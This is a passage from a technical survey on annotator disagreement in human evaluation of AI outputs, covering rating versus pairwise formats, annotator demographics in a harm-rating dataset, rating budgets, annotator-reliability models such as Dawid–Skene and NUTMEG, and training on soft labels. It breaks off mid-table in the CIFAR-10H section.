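Side-by-side comparisons produced the least agreement in Gecko, but a more recent study of paintings found the opposite. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in traditional Chinese painting to judge 150 paintings on brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception and overall quality. Five specialists judged each of three categories: landscapes, figures, and flowers and birds. They first rated every painting from 1 to 5. After a two-day break, the same specialists chose the better painting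 in each pair or declared a tie.

The researchers turned each specialist's answers into a ranking and measured agreement with Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings. It was 0.795 for the pairwise choices and 0.697 for the ratings. This comparison favours the choices, because each painting appeared in about 24 pairs but got only one rating per aspect from each specialist. A fairer test converts the ratings into choices, so that a painting rated 4 beats one rated 3. On the same pairs, the real choices still showed more agreement, though by a smaller margin, with an alpha of 0.37 compared with 0.31 for the converted ratings. All five specialists agreed on 42% of pairs when they chose directly and on 29% when their ratings were converted.

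This is partly because people use rating scales differently. Each specialist's average score ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were 1s or 5s ranged from 10% to 81%. A strict specialist and a generous one may rank the paintings in the same order and still appear to disagree about every painting. Choosing between two paintings removes this difference. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that practice may also have helped, because the specialists had already seen all the paintings when they made their choices.

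The choices took 108 hours in total, compared with 7 hours for the ratings. A ranking based on one specialist's choices correlated at 0.86 with the ranking based on all five specialists' choices. For ratings, the correlation was 0.79 with one specialist and 0.91 with three. Three specialists needed about an hour and a half in total for their ratings, while one needed about seven hours for the choices. These figures exaggerate the benefit of adding people, because any three of the five specialists will resemble the whole group more than one does. Even so, a team with a fixed budget may do better with ratings from more annotators than with choices from fewer, and more annotators also bring more points of view.

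The two studies probably differ because they asked different questions. Gecko's annotators compared how well images matched a prompt, which they could also check for each image on its own. The specialists judged beauty, which has no such reference point, and pairwise choices helped most with overall quality and artistic conception, the vaguest aspects. But pairwise choices do not guarantee agreement about beauty, as the designers in Zhu and colleagues' study showed. Many of Zhao and colleagues' pairs were easy to judge because they had deliberately selected good, medium and poor paintings.

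Choices give only an order, so Zhao and colleagues combined them with ratings. They used the choices to order the paintings, and they set the positions on the scale from 1 to 5 using a few paintings whose ratings the specialists agreed on. Each painting still gets a single score, but the researchers also plan to release the individual judgements.

### Who answers

The studies so far either relied on small groups of experts or did not analyse their annotators' backgrounds. *Whose View of Safety?* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about the choice of annotators. Its dataset, DIVE, contains judgements of how harmful 1,000 generated images are. Annotators saw each image with its prompt.

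The images came from Adversarial Nibbler, a public challenge to find harmless-looking prompts that produce unsafe images. Each image already had six judgements, one from the person who had submitted it as unsafe and five from annotators trained in safety policy. For each combination of topic and type of harm, Rastogi and colleagues first took images with three votes for "unsafe", then those with two, four, one, five and six, in that order. Images with two, three or four such votes made up 17% of the original collection and 53% of DIVE. The final set has 450 images that may show bias, 300 that may be sexually explicit and 250 that may be violent.

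The researchers recruited people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. They divided the participants into 30 groups by combining two genders, three age ranges and five ethnicities, and aimed for equal numbers in each. After they removed unreliable participants, 637 annotators remained, or about 21 per group. Each annotator saw around 50 images and rated, on a five-point scale, how harmful they found each one and how harmful they thought others would find it. They could also answer "unsure", select reasons and add comments.

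Between 20 and 30 of the groups rated each image, and an image received about 32 ratings on average. That is enough to estimate how a mixed group of people sees an image, but it is only about one rating per group. DIVE can therefore show how the ratings of young Latina women differ over many images, but not what they think of a particular image.

Overall agreement (alpha) was 0.24. The researchers looked for disputed images, which lowers alpha, so this figure is a poor guide to how often people disagree about ordinary generated images.

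#### The group association index

To find out whether people with similar backgrounds agree more, Rastogi and colleagues used the *group association index*:

index = agreement within the group / agreement between the group and everyone else

An index above 1 means that members agree more with each other than with outsiders, and an index below 1 means the reverse. For this calculation, each annotator's answer was the higher of their two harm scores. Some of the results:

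| Group | Agreement within the group | Agreement with others | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 18–27 | 0.33 | 0.24 | 1.38 |
| Black, aged 28–43 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 1.29 |
| White, aged 18–27 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.19 |
| Black, all ages | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.12 |
| Women | 0.25 | 0.24 | 1.04 |
| Men | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| Latino, aged 44 or over | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.83 |

The researchers calculated the index for 41 overlapping groups, so about two would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance. After they corrected for this, only three groups differed reliably from 1: Black annotators as a whole, and Black annotators in each of the two younger age ranges. Rastogi and colleagues' conclusion that narrower groups are more cohesive than broad ones holds for some combinations of age and ethnicity. But no combination of age and gender had a significant index, and members of some narrow groups agreed less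 with each other than with everyone else.

The ratio can also be high when agreement within the group is low. Young Black annotators have the highest index, but agreement among them is only 0.33, so a different member of the group would often have given a different answer.

#### How much demographics explain

The researchers call demographics "a crucial proxy for diverse viewpoints". Their effect sizes make that sound too strong. They estimated how likely it is that a rating from one group is higher than a rating from another, where 0.5 means no difference:

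| Comparison | Harm to oneself | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Women higher than men | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Black higher than White annotators | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Aged 18–27 higher than 44 or over | 0.503 | 0.502 |

Given one rating from a woman and one from a man, guessing that the higher one came from the woman would be right about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The difference by age is practically zero. All of these results were statistically significant (p < 0.01), but with about 32,000 ratings, even a trivial difference can be. Each person also gave about 50 ratings, and a test that treats those ratings as independent overstates the evidence.

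Small differences between individuals can still matter when a team averages ratings and applies a threshold. On a scale from 0 to 4, Black annotators gave an average of 1.20 for harm to themselves, and White annotators gave 0.77. The researchers simulated the usual practice of averaging five ratings, once with annotators from a single group and once with everyone else. The South Asian, Latino and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 images as biased that the other annotators would probably have passed, or about 6% of the 450 images in this category. The set contained many borderline cases. A company that screens millions of images would notice this difference, even though ethnicity is a weak predictor of how a person will rate any one image.

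This supports recruiting a varied group of annotators, but not treating one member of a group as its representative or assuming that a group with the right demographics holds all the relevant opinions. DIVE's annotators all spoke fluent English, had at least some further education and had agreed to see harmful content. Its categories were also broad, with "South Asian" including Southeast Asian people and "East Asian" including Middle Eastern people. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that future work examine people's values and cultural backgrounds.

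Equal group sizes make it easier to compare groups, but a plain average over all the annotators then gives each group the same weight, whatever its share of the population. To estimate what the British or American public thinks, researchers have to reweight the answers, which they can only do if the dataset records each annotator's group.

### How many ratings per item

Suppose 60% of all potential annotators would call an image attractive. With n randomly chosen annotators, the standard error of the observed share is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), which is 0.22 for five annotators and 0.07 for 50. With five, the majority would say "not attractive" about 32% of the time. A team needs four times as many annotators to halve the standard error.

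Few projects can afford 50 ratings for every item, so they have to choose between more items and more ratings per item. If the goal is an average score for a whole model, more items are better. With N items and K ratings for each, the variance of the average is

(K × variance between items + variance within items) / (N × K)

This assumes that the ratings of an item are independent. For a fixed total N × K, the variance is lowest when K is 1. If both variances are 1 and the team can pay for 1,000 ratings, the standard error is 0.04 with one rating for each of 1,000 items and 0.08 with five ratings for each of 200. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) reached the same conclusion with real ratings, where one rating per document gave more stable rankings of systems than two ratings per document on half as many documents. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges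 Worth?* (2026) cites a similar result by Dorner and Hardt for large budgets and comparisons with two possible answers.

But with one rating per item, you can't see whether people disagree, and some measures become misleading. *Total variation* adds up the differences between the predicted and observed shares of each answer. If a single annotator rates the image that 60% of people find attractive, the observed share is always 0 or 1. A model that correctly predicts 60% then has an average total variation of 0.96, while a model that predicts 100% has 0.80 and appears better. With a very large number of ratings, the values are 0 and 0.80, so the correct model scores better.

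Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, studied this choice with simulations based on real datasets, most of them about toxic, offensive or unsafe text. They simulated human annotators, a model that answers just as people do, and a worse model with some random noise. They then looked for the smallest total number of ratings that reliably identified the better model, and for the division between items and ratings that gave the strongest result. The table shows some of their results, with the number of items calculated from the other two figures:

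| Dataset | Accuracy against the majority vote | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 ratings: 2,500 items × 1 | 1,000 ratings: about 8 items × 120 |
| Unsafe chatbot conversations | 1,000 ratings: 1,000 items × 1 | 500 ratings: about 6 items × 80 |
| Offensive text, 21 countries | 2,500 ratings: 1,250 items × 2 | 1,000 ratings: about 7 items × 140 |
| Job-related tweets, 12 answers | 500 ratings: 5 items × 100 | 250 ratings: about 1 item × 240 |

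Collecting as many items as possible usually worked best for accuracy, while collecting many ratings per item worked best for total variation. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) recommend more items for testing whether a model matches the majority, and often more than ten annotators per item for testing whether it matches the range of opinion. They consider about 1,000 ratings enough if the team divides them well. In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few for numerical ratings, and that up to 100 could be worthwhile.

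The principle is convincing, but the exact numbers are not safe to copy. A test with one to eight items can't represent the variety of images or comments a model will encounter. Such a small test works in the simulation because every item comes from the same simple distribution and the worse model is equally noisy on all of them. A real model may handle portraits well and fail on crowds. The best number of ratings per item also depends on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the strongest significance test, one to ten ratings per item were best for total variation. They say they have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data.

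The simulation also made the simplifying assumption that every rating came from a different person. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) corrected this in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* by resampling real annotators together with all their answers. In the dataset of toxic comments, the same people had rated all 20 comments in a batch. Accounting for this raised the number of ratings needed to identify the more accurate model from 500 to 2,500. A strict annotator affects the ratings of every comment in the batch, so 20 ratings from one person contain less information than 20 ratings from 20 people.

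A team can also vary the number of ratings per item. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests predicting which items will divide people and assigning more annotators to those. The predictions correlated moderately with the actual disagreement, but they often underestimated it on items where people held opposing views, so a plan based on them would give too few ratings to some of the items that need them most. It may be safer to collect a few ratings for every item and then add more where the first annotators disagree, although five people will sometimes agree by chance on an item that divides the public.

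Estimating the distribution of answers takes more annotators than finding a consensus. *KαLOS finds Consensus* (2026) reports that, in simulated annotations of objects in images, an agreement score improved little beyond six to eight annotators. But with eight annotators, a 60% share still has a standard error of 17 percentage points. A reasonable compromise for both ranking models and measuring disagreement is to collect one or two ratings for most items and 30 to 50 for a random subset.

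### What to store

A dataset should contain every individual answer, including "unsure" and skipped items, because individual answers can't be recovered from averages or soft labels. Recording "unsure" as a middling score would misrepresent an annotator who didn't recognise a landmark. Eldesokey and colleagues discovered how much reference images helped only because they had kept "unsure" as a separate answer.

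Each answer also needs a code that identifies the annotator across items. Suppose 100 images each get three votes for "attractive" and two against. The same two people may have voted against every image, or the dissenters may have varied. The soft labels are identical, but the first case suggests that two people have different taste or a stricter standard, while the second suggests 100 close decisions. Without the codes, nobody can distinguish the two cases, correct for a strict annotator or do the analysis that raised the estimate for toxic comments fivefold. Pandita and colleagues note that standard evaluations often lack such codes.

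Recording annotators' reasons along with their scores helps to explain why they disagree. DIVE includes 5,372 free-text comments and the type of harm that annotators saw in each image. Two people may give an image the same harm score even though one sees a stereotype and the other sees violence. The exact wording of the question, the instructions and any reference images belong in the record too, since the Gecko results show that another format might have favoured another model.

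Even when a random code replaces an annotator's name, their age, gender, ethnicity and dozens of comments may be enough for someone to recognise them, especially in a group of about 21 people. Annotators should therefore know before they start whether a project will publish their individual answers or only totals. DIVE's participants consented to the use of their data for research. The painting specialists knew that their judgements would become part of a dataset, and Zhao and colleagues leave their identities out of it. A team that asks only for permission to publish averages may later have to withhold the individual answers or contact hundreds of people again.

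## Telling annotator error from difference of opinion

A team that has kept every answer, with a code for each annotator, can try to find out why its annotators disagreed. Someone who clicks at random, someone who misread the instructions and someone with unusual taste may all differ from the majority equally often. To tell them apart, the team can repeat a question, compare their answers with those of particular colleagues, or ask for their reasons.

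### Where disagreement comes from

*Beyond Consensus* (Xu and Jurgens, 2026), a survey of more than 110 works on language data, traces disagreement to the data, the task and the annotator. A text may be ambiguous, noisy or too short to judge. A task may have vague instructions, an awkward interface or a scale with very fine steps. Annotators bring personal preferences and group backgrounds, and they also make mistakes or rush to earn more. These causes interact, since the same text can be clear with one set of answer options and ambiguous with another.

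The survey also separates systematic from random variation, because a model can learn only the systematic part. Personal leanings are often systematic. For example, more agreeable and conscientious annotators tend to give more lenient ratings. Group differences can also be systematic, depending on the task. Political and racial attitudes correlate with toxicity judgements, but demographics do not consistently explain word-similarity judgements. Even a vague question can produce systematic differences if each annotator interprets it consistently.

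An annotator can answer consistently and still be wrong. In *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds* (Welinder et al., 2010), people sorted pictures of invented creatures into two classes. The instructions about colour were ambiguous, and a few annotators consistently gave the reverse of the intended answer. Conversely, someone who finds an image neither ugly nor attractive may change their answer from one day to the next without making a mistake. Statistics can show whether a difference recurs, but deciding whether it is legitimate usually takes some knowledge of the question.

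### Attention items and repeated questions

The simplest check is an attention item, a question whose answer no attentive person would dispute. Someone who answers at random has a 50% chance of passing one yes/no item and about a 3% chance of passing all five if there are five. If an item involves any judgement, the check will remove people for their opinions. The check also catches only gross carelessness, because an annotator who can recognise a dog in a picture may still have no settled view on whether the picture is beautiful.

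A team can check whether an annotator's view is settled by asking the same question again later. Researchers rarely do this. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how often annotators agreed with their own earlier labels. They then had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four tasks, and label them again two weeks later.

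| Task | Two annotators agree | An annotator repeats their own answer | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the text offensive? | 68.3% | 74.4% | 6.1 |
| Is it positive, negative or objective? | 63.6% | 69.2% | 5.6 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 58.6% | 72.6% | 14.0 |
| Does a phrase refer to something? | 76.2% | 80.5% | 4.3 |
| All four | 66.7% | 74.2% | 7.5 |

On average, annotators changed about a quarter of their answers when asked again. The last column shows the rate at which two annotators disagreed minus the rate at which one annotator changed their own answer. This difference is a rough estimate of how much lasting differences between people contributed to disagreement. If all annotators had the same probability of calling a given text offensive, and their answers varied only by chance, the two rates would be equal. Two annotators disagreed about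 offensiveness 31.7% of the time, whereas chance variation alone would have produced 25.6%.

This result doesn't show that most disagreement about offensive language comes from annotators wavering. Abercrombie and colleagues chose items on which earlier annotators had disagreed, which probably included many borderline cases, and 16 people is a small sample. But the result is a good reason not to treat every minority answer as a firm opinion. Removing a few bad annotators wouldn't have solved the problem either, because all 16 had a perfect approval record on the recruitment website and their individual consistency ranged only from 67.5% to 81.5%.

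Abercrombie and colleagues hoped to classify items by how much annotators agreed with each other and with their own earlier answers. If annotators disagreed with each other but repeated their own answers, the item would be subjective. If they also contradicted themselves, the item would be ambiguous or difficult, or the annotation would be poor. The experiment did not support this scheme. Two researchers labelled the items as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, but they often disagreed, and their final labels had no significant relationship with the measured agreement. Earlier studies also found that annotators were less consistent when more time passed before they labelled an item again. They may remember their answers after a short gap, or change their minds during a long one.

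#### Consistency in preference data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models to give answers that people rate highly, so it depends on those ratings being meaningful. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for contradictions in two datasets of human ratings. In PRISM, one annotator gave the same exchange, a "Hello" followed by a standard chatbot greeting, ratings of 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In PluriHarms, people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts made the same request in different words, and an annotator's two ratings for a pair differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

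Some of these differences may be reasonable. One pair was about how to make a nuclear reactor produce more power while bypassing its safety systems. The two versions' average ratings differed by 15 points, but annotators may have thought the wording changed the danger. The paper's higher figure for PluriHarms, 36% inconsistent, is less informative because it includes four pairs in which one prompt was meant to be more harmful than the other.

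Ghafouri and colleagues place responses on a continuum, from answers with no opinion behind them, through opinions formed on the spot, to firm preferences. They found no simple way to separate good annotators from bad ones. People who had passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings, and demographic, ideological and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation between annotators.

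They also measured the effect of removing inconsistent annotators. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the ratings within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance of an equally large random sample of that person's ratings. Removing annotators with high ratios reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. Annotators with ratios below the median rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average, and the researchers conclude that inconsistency makes the results more lenient.

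However, careful annotators can also have high ratios, because prompts on the same theme can differ greatly in harm. Someone who calls every prompt about privacy dangerous gets a low ratio, while someone who distinguishes a plan to leak medical records from a harmless question gets a high one. Removing people with high ratios may therefore remove careful annotators along with careless ones, and the 18.6% shows how much such a choice can matter.

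### Scale use, recurring splits and reasons

A repeat test doesn't catch someone who answers "3" every time, because that person is consistent. You can find them by checking each annotator's mean and spread. These figures also show who is strict and who avoids the ends of the scale, provided everyone judged the same items or a random selection of them.

Subtracting each annotator's mean rating and dividing by their standard deviation can correct for differences in how annotators use the scale. This is reasonable if the team only wants to rank images, but it can erase real opinions if the team wants to know whether an image is acceptable. An annotator who rates most images as harmful may have stricter standards than others, rather than a different way of using the numbers.

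A team should then check whether the same annotators keep voting together. Suppose five annotators judge 100 images, and every vote is three to two. Five people form ten pairs, so if dissent is random, each pair will be the minority on about ten images. A pair that is the minority on 60 images almost certainly shares a taste, a standard or a misunderstanding. The comparison needs many items that both annotators judged, because with 50 items the standard error of a pair's agreement rate is about seven percentage points.

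Welinder and colleagues asked people whether they could see a duck in each of 240 photographs, with 40 annotators per photograph. Some annotators accepted only ducks, others also accepted grebes, and a third group accepted grebes and geese as well. The last two groups were wrong, because grebes and geese are not ducks. If the question had been which birds are beautiful, the same pattern of answers would have been a difference of taste.

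Written reasons can help tell error from difference of opinion. An annotator who writes "duck, because of the long black neck" has mistaken a goose for a duck. Reasons can also reveal that people understood a word differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each annotator could give the same answer every time, so repeating the question would not expose this difference. Collecting and reviewing reasons, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues did, takes a lot of time, so a team might do it only for a sample of the items that annotators disagree on. People can also invent a reason after choosing an answer, so a reason doesn't prove what they thought beforehand.

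### The Dawid–Skene model

Most datasets have no repeated questions or written reasons. Statistical models try to estimate each annotator's reliability from the answers alone. The best known comes from Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, who were concerned with errors in patients' medical records. Their model assumes that each item has one true label, which nobody observes. Each annotator has a *confusion matrix*, a table of how likely they are to give each answer for each true label. For a yes/no question, it might look like this:

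| | Annotator says yes | Annotator says no |
|---|---|---|
| True label is yes | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| True label is no | 0.40 | 0.60 |

This annotator says "yes" too readily, so a "no" from them is strong evidence and a "yes" is weaker. They are 12 times as likely to say "no" when the true label is "no" as when it is "yes", but only 2.4 times as likely to say "yes" when the true label is "yes" as when it is "no".

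If we knew the true labels, we could count each annotator's errors, and if we knew the error rates, we could estimate the labels. *Expectation-maximisation* starts without either and alternates between them:

1. Start with a guess for each item, such as the share of votes for each answer.
2. Treat these guesses as the truth, and estimate every annotator's confusion matrix and how common each label is.
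3. Use those estimates to recalculate the probability of each label for every item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Here is step 3 for one item. An annotator who is right 90% of the time says "yes", and two who are right 60% of the time say "no". Assume that both labels are equally common and that each annotator is equally accurate on both. If the true label is "yes", the probability of these answers is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If it is "no", the probability is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The probability of "yes" is therefore

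0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036) = 0.8

The model gives "yes" the higher probability, although the majority said "no". With these accuracies, it would take six of the weaker annotators to outvote the stronger one. In the next round of step 2, the item counts as 0.8 of a "yes" item and 0.2 of a "no" item, so the first annotator gets credit for 0.8 of a correct answer and the other two get 0.2 each.

#### When the question has no single answer

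Suppose five people judge whether 100 images are attractive. Three share one taste and two share another, and each person would repeat their answers if asked again. The two groups agree on 60 images and disagree on 40, and each group finds half of those 40 attractive.

The initial vote favours the group of three on all 40 disputed images. Step 2 then gives those three an accuracy of 100% and the other two 60%, the same as the weak annotators in the previous example. Step 3 uses these accuracies and produces the original labels again, so the model converges. It classifies two perfectly consistent people as unreliable because it cannot represent a second valid answer.

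The same data suggest that the model doesn't fit. It assumes that annotators' errors are independent of each other, given the true label. Two such annotators with an accuracy of 60% should both be wrong on about 16% of the images (0.4 × 0.4), but these two are both "wrong" on 40%. Anyone who uses the model on subjective questions should look for such shared errors before excluding annotators with low scores.

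### Versions for images and quality ratings

In computer vision, Welinder and colleagues extended this approach with a model that describes each image by a few unknown features. It describes each annotator by the weight they give to those features, how strict they are and how noisy their judgements are. An annotator says "yes" when the weighted sum of the features exceeds their threshold. In their experiment with invented creatures, the researchers told some people to sort by height and others by colour, and the model recovered both groups from the answers alone.

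On the duck photographs, 75.4% of the labels from Welinder and colleagues' model were correct, compared with 68.3% for a majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD, an earlier model that accounts for image difficulty and annotator competence but not strictness. GLAD's result is evidence that a model of annotators can do worse than simple voting if it omits an important way in which they differ. Welinder and colleagues' model still assumes one true class for each image, so it can identify a school of thought among annotators but label images in ways that group disagrees with.

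*Learning From Noisy Labels By Regularized Estimation Of Annotator Confusion* (Tanno, Saeedi and colleagues, 2019) estimates a confusion matrix for each annotator while training an image classifier. The classifier predicts the true label from the image, and each matrix converts that prediction into the answer that annotator is likely to give. Because the classifier learns from similar images, the method can work even when each image has only one label.

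Several explanations can fit the same data. If an annotator labels 20% of cats as dogs, the annotator may be making mistakes, or the classifier may be identifying cats incorrectly. Tanno and colleagues resolve this by adding a term to the training objective that favours low estimates of annotator accuracy, so the model attributes as much of the confusion to the annotators as the data allow. They proved that this recovers the correct matrices if the model fits the annotators' answers and, averaged over annotators, each label is more likely for images of its class than for images of any other class.

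In a test on small pictures of animals and vehicles, four simulated annotators were right only 45% of the time on average. With one label per image, the method was 77.7% accurate, compared with 36.0% for a classifier that treated every label as correct. It also outperformed the alternatives at identifying which of six views of the heart a real ultrasound image showed. But the researchers used only ultrasound images on which the three most experienced specialists agreed, so each image probably did have one correct answer. A method that looks for as much annotator error as possible starts from the wrong assumption when people are judging beauty.

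Ratings need a different model, since they have no confusion matrix with a few simple categories. Li, Bampis and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Model for Subject Behavior in Subjective Experiments*, describe a rating of video quality as

rating = true quality + annotator's bias + annotator's inconsistency × random noise

The calculation starts with each video's average rating as its score. An annotator's bias is their average deviation from these scores, and their inconsistency is the standard deviation of what remains after subtracting that bias. Each video's score is then recalculated as the average of its bias-corrected ratings, weighted by 1 / inconsistency². These steps repeat until the scores converge.

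Suppose three annotators rate a video 4, 3 and 1. Their biases are +0.5, −0.5 and 0, and their inconsistencies are 0.5, 0.5 and 2. After subtracting the biases, the ratings are 3.5, 3.5 and 1, with weights of 4, 4 and 0.25. The estimated quality is 3.42, while the plain mean is 2.67. The biases must add up to zero, because we can't tell from the ratings alone whether everyone is too generous.

Li and colleagues' model fitted all 22 datasets they tested better than plain averaging and two standard procedures. In one dataset, a software fault had scrambled four people's scores. The standard rule for excluding annotators caught three of the four, while the new model assigned high inconsistency to all four and so gave their ratings little weight. An earlier model, in *Recover Subjective Quality Scores from Noisy Measurements* (2016), also estimates how ambiguous each video's content is, so that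 a confusing scene doesn't make the people who rated it look unreliable.

The models make different assumptions, which determine what happens to someone with a consistent minority opinion:

| Model | Assumed truth | Explanation for other answers | Consistent minority opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dawid–Skene | One label per item | Each annotator's fixed error rates | Counts as low accuracy |
| Features and thresholds (Welinder) | One class per image | Different features, strictness and noise | Visible as a group, but the image gets one label |
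| Confusion matrices with a classifier (Tanno) | One class per image, predictable from the image | Error rates that depend only on the true class | Counts as low accuracy |
| Bias and inconsistency (Li) | One quality score per video | A constant shift and random noise | Subtracted if it is only strictness, otherwise counts as noise |

An annotator who loves the videos that others hate may have no overall bias, because their high and low ratings cancel out. Li and colleagues' model would treat this annotator much like the four with scrambled scores, even if the annotator gave the same ratings when asked again.

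### One answer for each group

*NUTMEG* (Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens, 2025) relaxes the assumption of a single truth by estimating one true label for each group of annotators. In the model, an annotator either gives their group's label or "spams", which covers any deviation, including honest mistakes. The model therefore keeps differences between groups but treats differences within a group as noise.

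Ivey and colleagues tested this on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority. Each of 500 items had five answers. As the groups disagreed on more items, Dawid–Skene and four other methods, including majority voting, became steadily worse at recovering the minority's labels, while NUTMEG recovered most of them. NUTMEG's estimates of each annotator's reliability had a 0.81 correlation with the true values, compared with 0.58 for MACE, a similar model that assumes each item has one correct answer. The simulations follow NUTMEG's assumptions, so the test favours it. Even so, NUTMEG overestimated disagreement between the groups when there was very little, so a small estimated difference is weak evidence of a real one.

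Recovering the labels of a small group also takes many more answers per item. In simulations where 30% of annotators belonged to the minority, five answers per item were enough to recover 92% of its labels. When the minority's share was 10%, even 15 answers were not enough. With five randomly chosen annotators, 59% of items would have no one from a group that small, and with 15 annotators, 21% still would. Recruiting a set number of people from each group is more efficient than adding annotators at random.

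The results on real data were mixed. Ivey and colleagues trained language models on ratings of politeness and offensiveness, grouping annotators by gender, age, race or education, and compared the predictions with the answers of different annotators from the same groups. For politeness, models trained on NUTMEG's labels came closer to those answers than models trained on majority votes, MACE's labels or the original individual answers. For offensiveness, the differences were not significant. They suspect that disagreement about offensiveness had little to do with the groups, since people differed over matters such as whether swearing makes an encouraging comment offensive.

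A team using NUTMEG could group annotators by how they answer instead of by demographics, although Ivey and colleagues did not test this. The choice of groups matters because the model removes any variation the groups don't capture. For example, a single label for the young Black annotators in Rastogi and colleagues' study would hide a lot of disagreement within that group.

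## Training on the distribution of answers

Dawid and Skene's model and most of its successors produce one label per item, and NUTMEG produces one label per item for each group. A developer can also leave the answers as they are and train a model to predict what share of annotators gave each one. An ordinary classifier can do this because it already gives every possible answer a probability. Only the training target changes, from a hard label to a soft label.

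### The loss and its gradient

For each possible answer k, a classifier computes a number zₖ, known as a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

qₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The loss for one item is the cross-entropy between the annotators' answers p and the prediction q. Inserting the formula for q gives

L = −Σ pₖ log qₖ = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − Σ pₖ zₖ

The derivative with respect to one logit shows how training changes the prediction. The first term contributes qₖ and the second contributes pₖ, so

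∂L/∂zₖ = qₖ − pₖ

Training moves each logit in the direction that lowers the loss. If 60% of annotators said "yes" and the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5, the derivative of the loss with respect to the "yes" logit is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1, so the logit goes up. The logits stop moving when every probability equals the share of annotators who gave that answer. Every other prediction has a higher loss, because cross-entropy exceeds its minimum by the KL divergence between the annotators' distribution and the model's, which is zero only when the two are equal.

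Take the ten annotators from earlier who looked for a visible artefact, of whom six said yes, three were unsure and one said no. With natural logarithms, which give the loss in units called nats, predicting exactly these shares costs

0.6 × 0.51 + 0.3 × 1.20 + 0.1 × 2.30 = 0.90

A model that is almost certain of "yes" pays far more for the four annotators who answered something else:

0.6 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 4.61 + 0.1 × 4.61 = 1.85

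Both predictions name the same winner, and a hard label reverses their order:

| Prediction (yes, unsure, no) | Loss, soft label | Gradient, soft label | Loss, hard label | Gradient, hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.90 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.51 | −0.40, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.85 | 0.38, −0.29, −0.09 | 0.02 | −0.02, 0.01, 0.01 |

With the hard label, a model that matched the annotators exactly would get a strong push towards certainty, and the overconfident model would get a small push to become even more certain.

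A real model can't adjust its prediction for each image independently, because all images share the same parameters. It learns roughly the average target of the images it represents similarly. Suppose 60% of people would call each of many similar images attractive. If each target is the majority vote of five annotators, about 68% of the targets will be "attractive", and the model will predict about 68%. With 51 annotators per image, the vote matches the majority opinion more often, and the model will predict about 93%. So if the team trains on majority votes, collecting more votes per image moves the prediction further from the true 60%.

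If a model can predict any distribution, KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) both have their minimum where the model's prediction q equals the annotators' distribution p. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* argues for soft labels partly on the mistaken basis that this is true only of KL(p‖q). It warns that KL(q‖p) has its minimum at (1, 0, 0) when the annotators' answers are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), but KL(q‖p) is log(1/0.6), or 0.51 nats, at (1, 0, 0) and zero at (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). KL(q‖p) favours a single peak only when the model cannot match the target, for instance when it has to fit one bell curve to a distribution with two peaks.

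A better reason to put the annotators' distribution first, as in KL(p‖q), is that KL(q‖p) is infinite whenever an option gets no votes, because softmax gives every option a nonzero probability. With ten options and a handful of votes per image, almost every image has an option that nobody chose.

### CIFAR-10H

The best-known test of soft labels in computer vision is *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (Peterson, Battleday and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the CIFAR-10H dataset. The researchers asked 2,571 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to sort the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, each 32 by 32 pixels, into ten categories, such as cat, deer, ship and truck. Each person sorted 200 images, with an obvious one after every 20 as an attention check. After removing 14 people who failed too many checks, the researchers had 511,400 judgements, or about 51 per image. They paid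 each person $1.50, for a total of less than $4,000.

Peterson and colleagues chose such small images because people rarely disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects. Even so, about 30% of the images accounted for most of the disagreement. A team could save money by collecting many votes only for images like those, if it can find them in advance.

The researchers trained each of eight types of image classifier twice, once on the soft labels and once on the dataset's original hard labels. They then tested the classifiers on other CIFAR-10 images and on sets of images that were increasingly different from CIFAR-10. The most different set contained animals missing from the original categories, such as gazelles, which counted as deer, and zebras, which counted as horses.

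| Test images | Accuracy, hard labels | Accuracy, soft labels | Cross-entropy, hard labels | Cross-entropy, soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other CIFAR-10 images | 83.5% | 84.5% | 0.7 | 0.5 |
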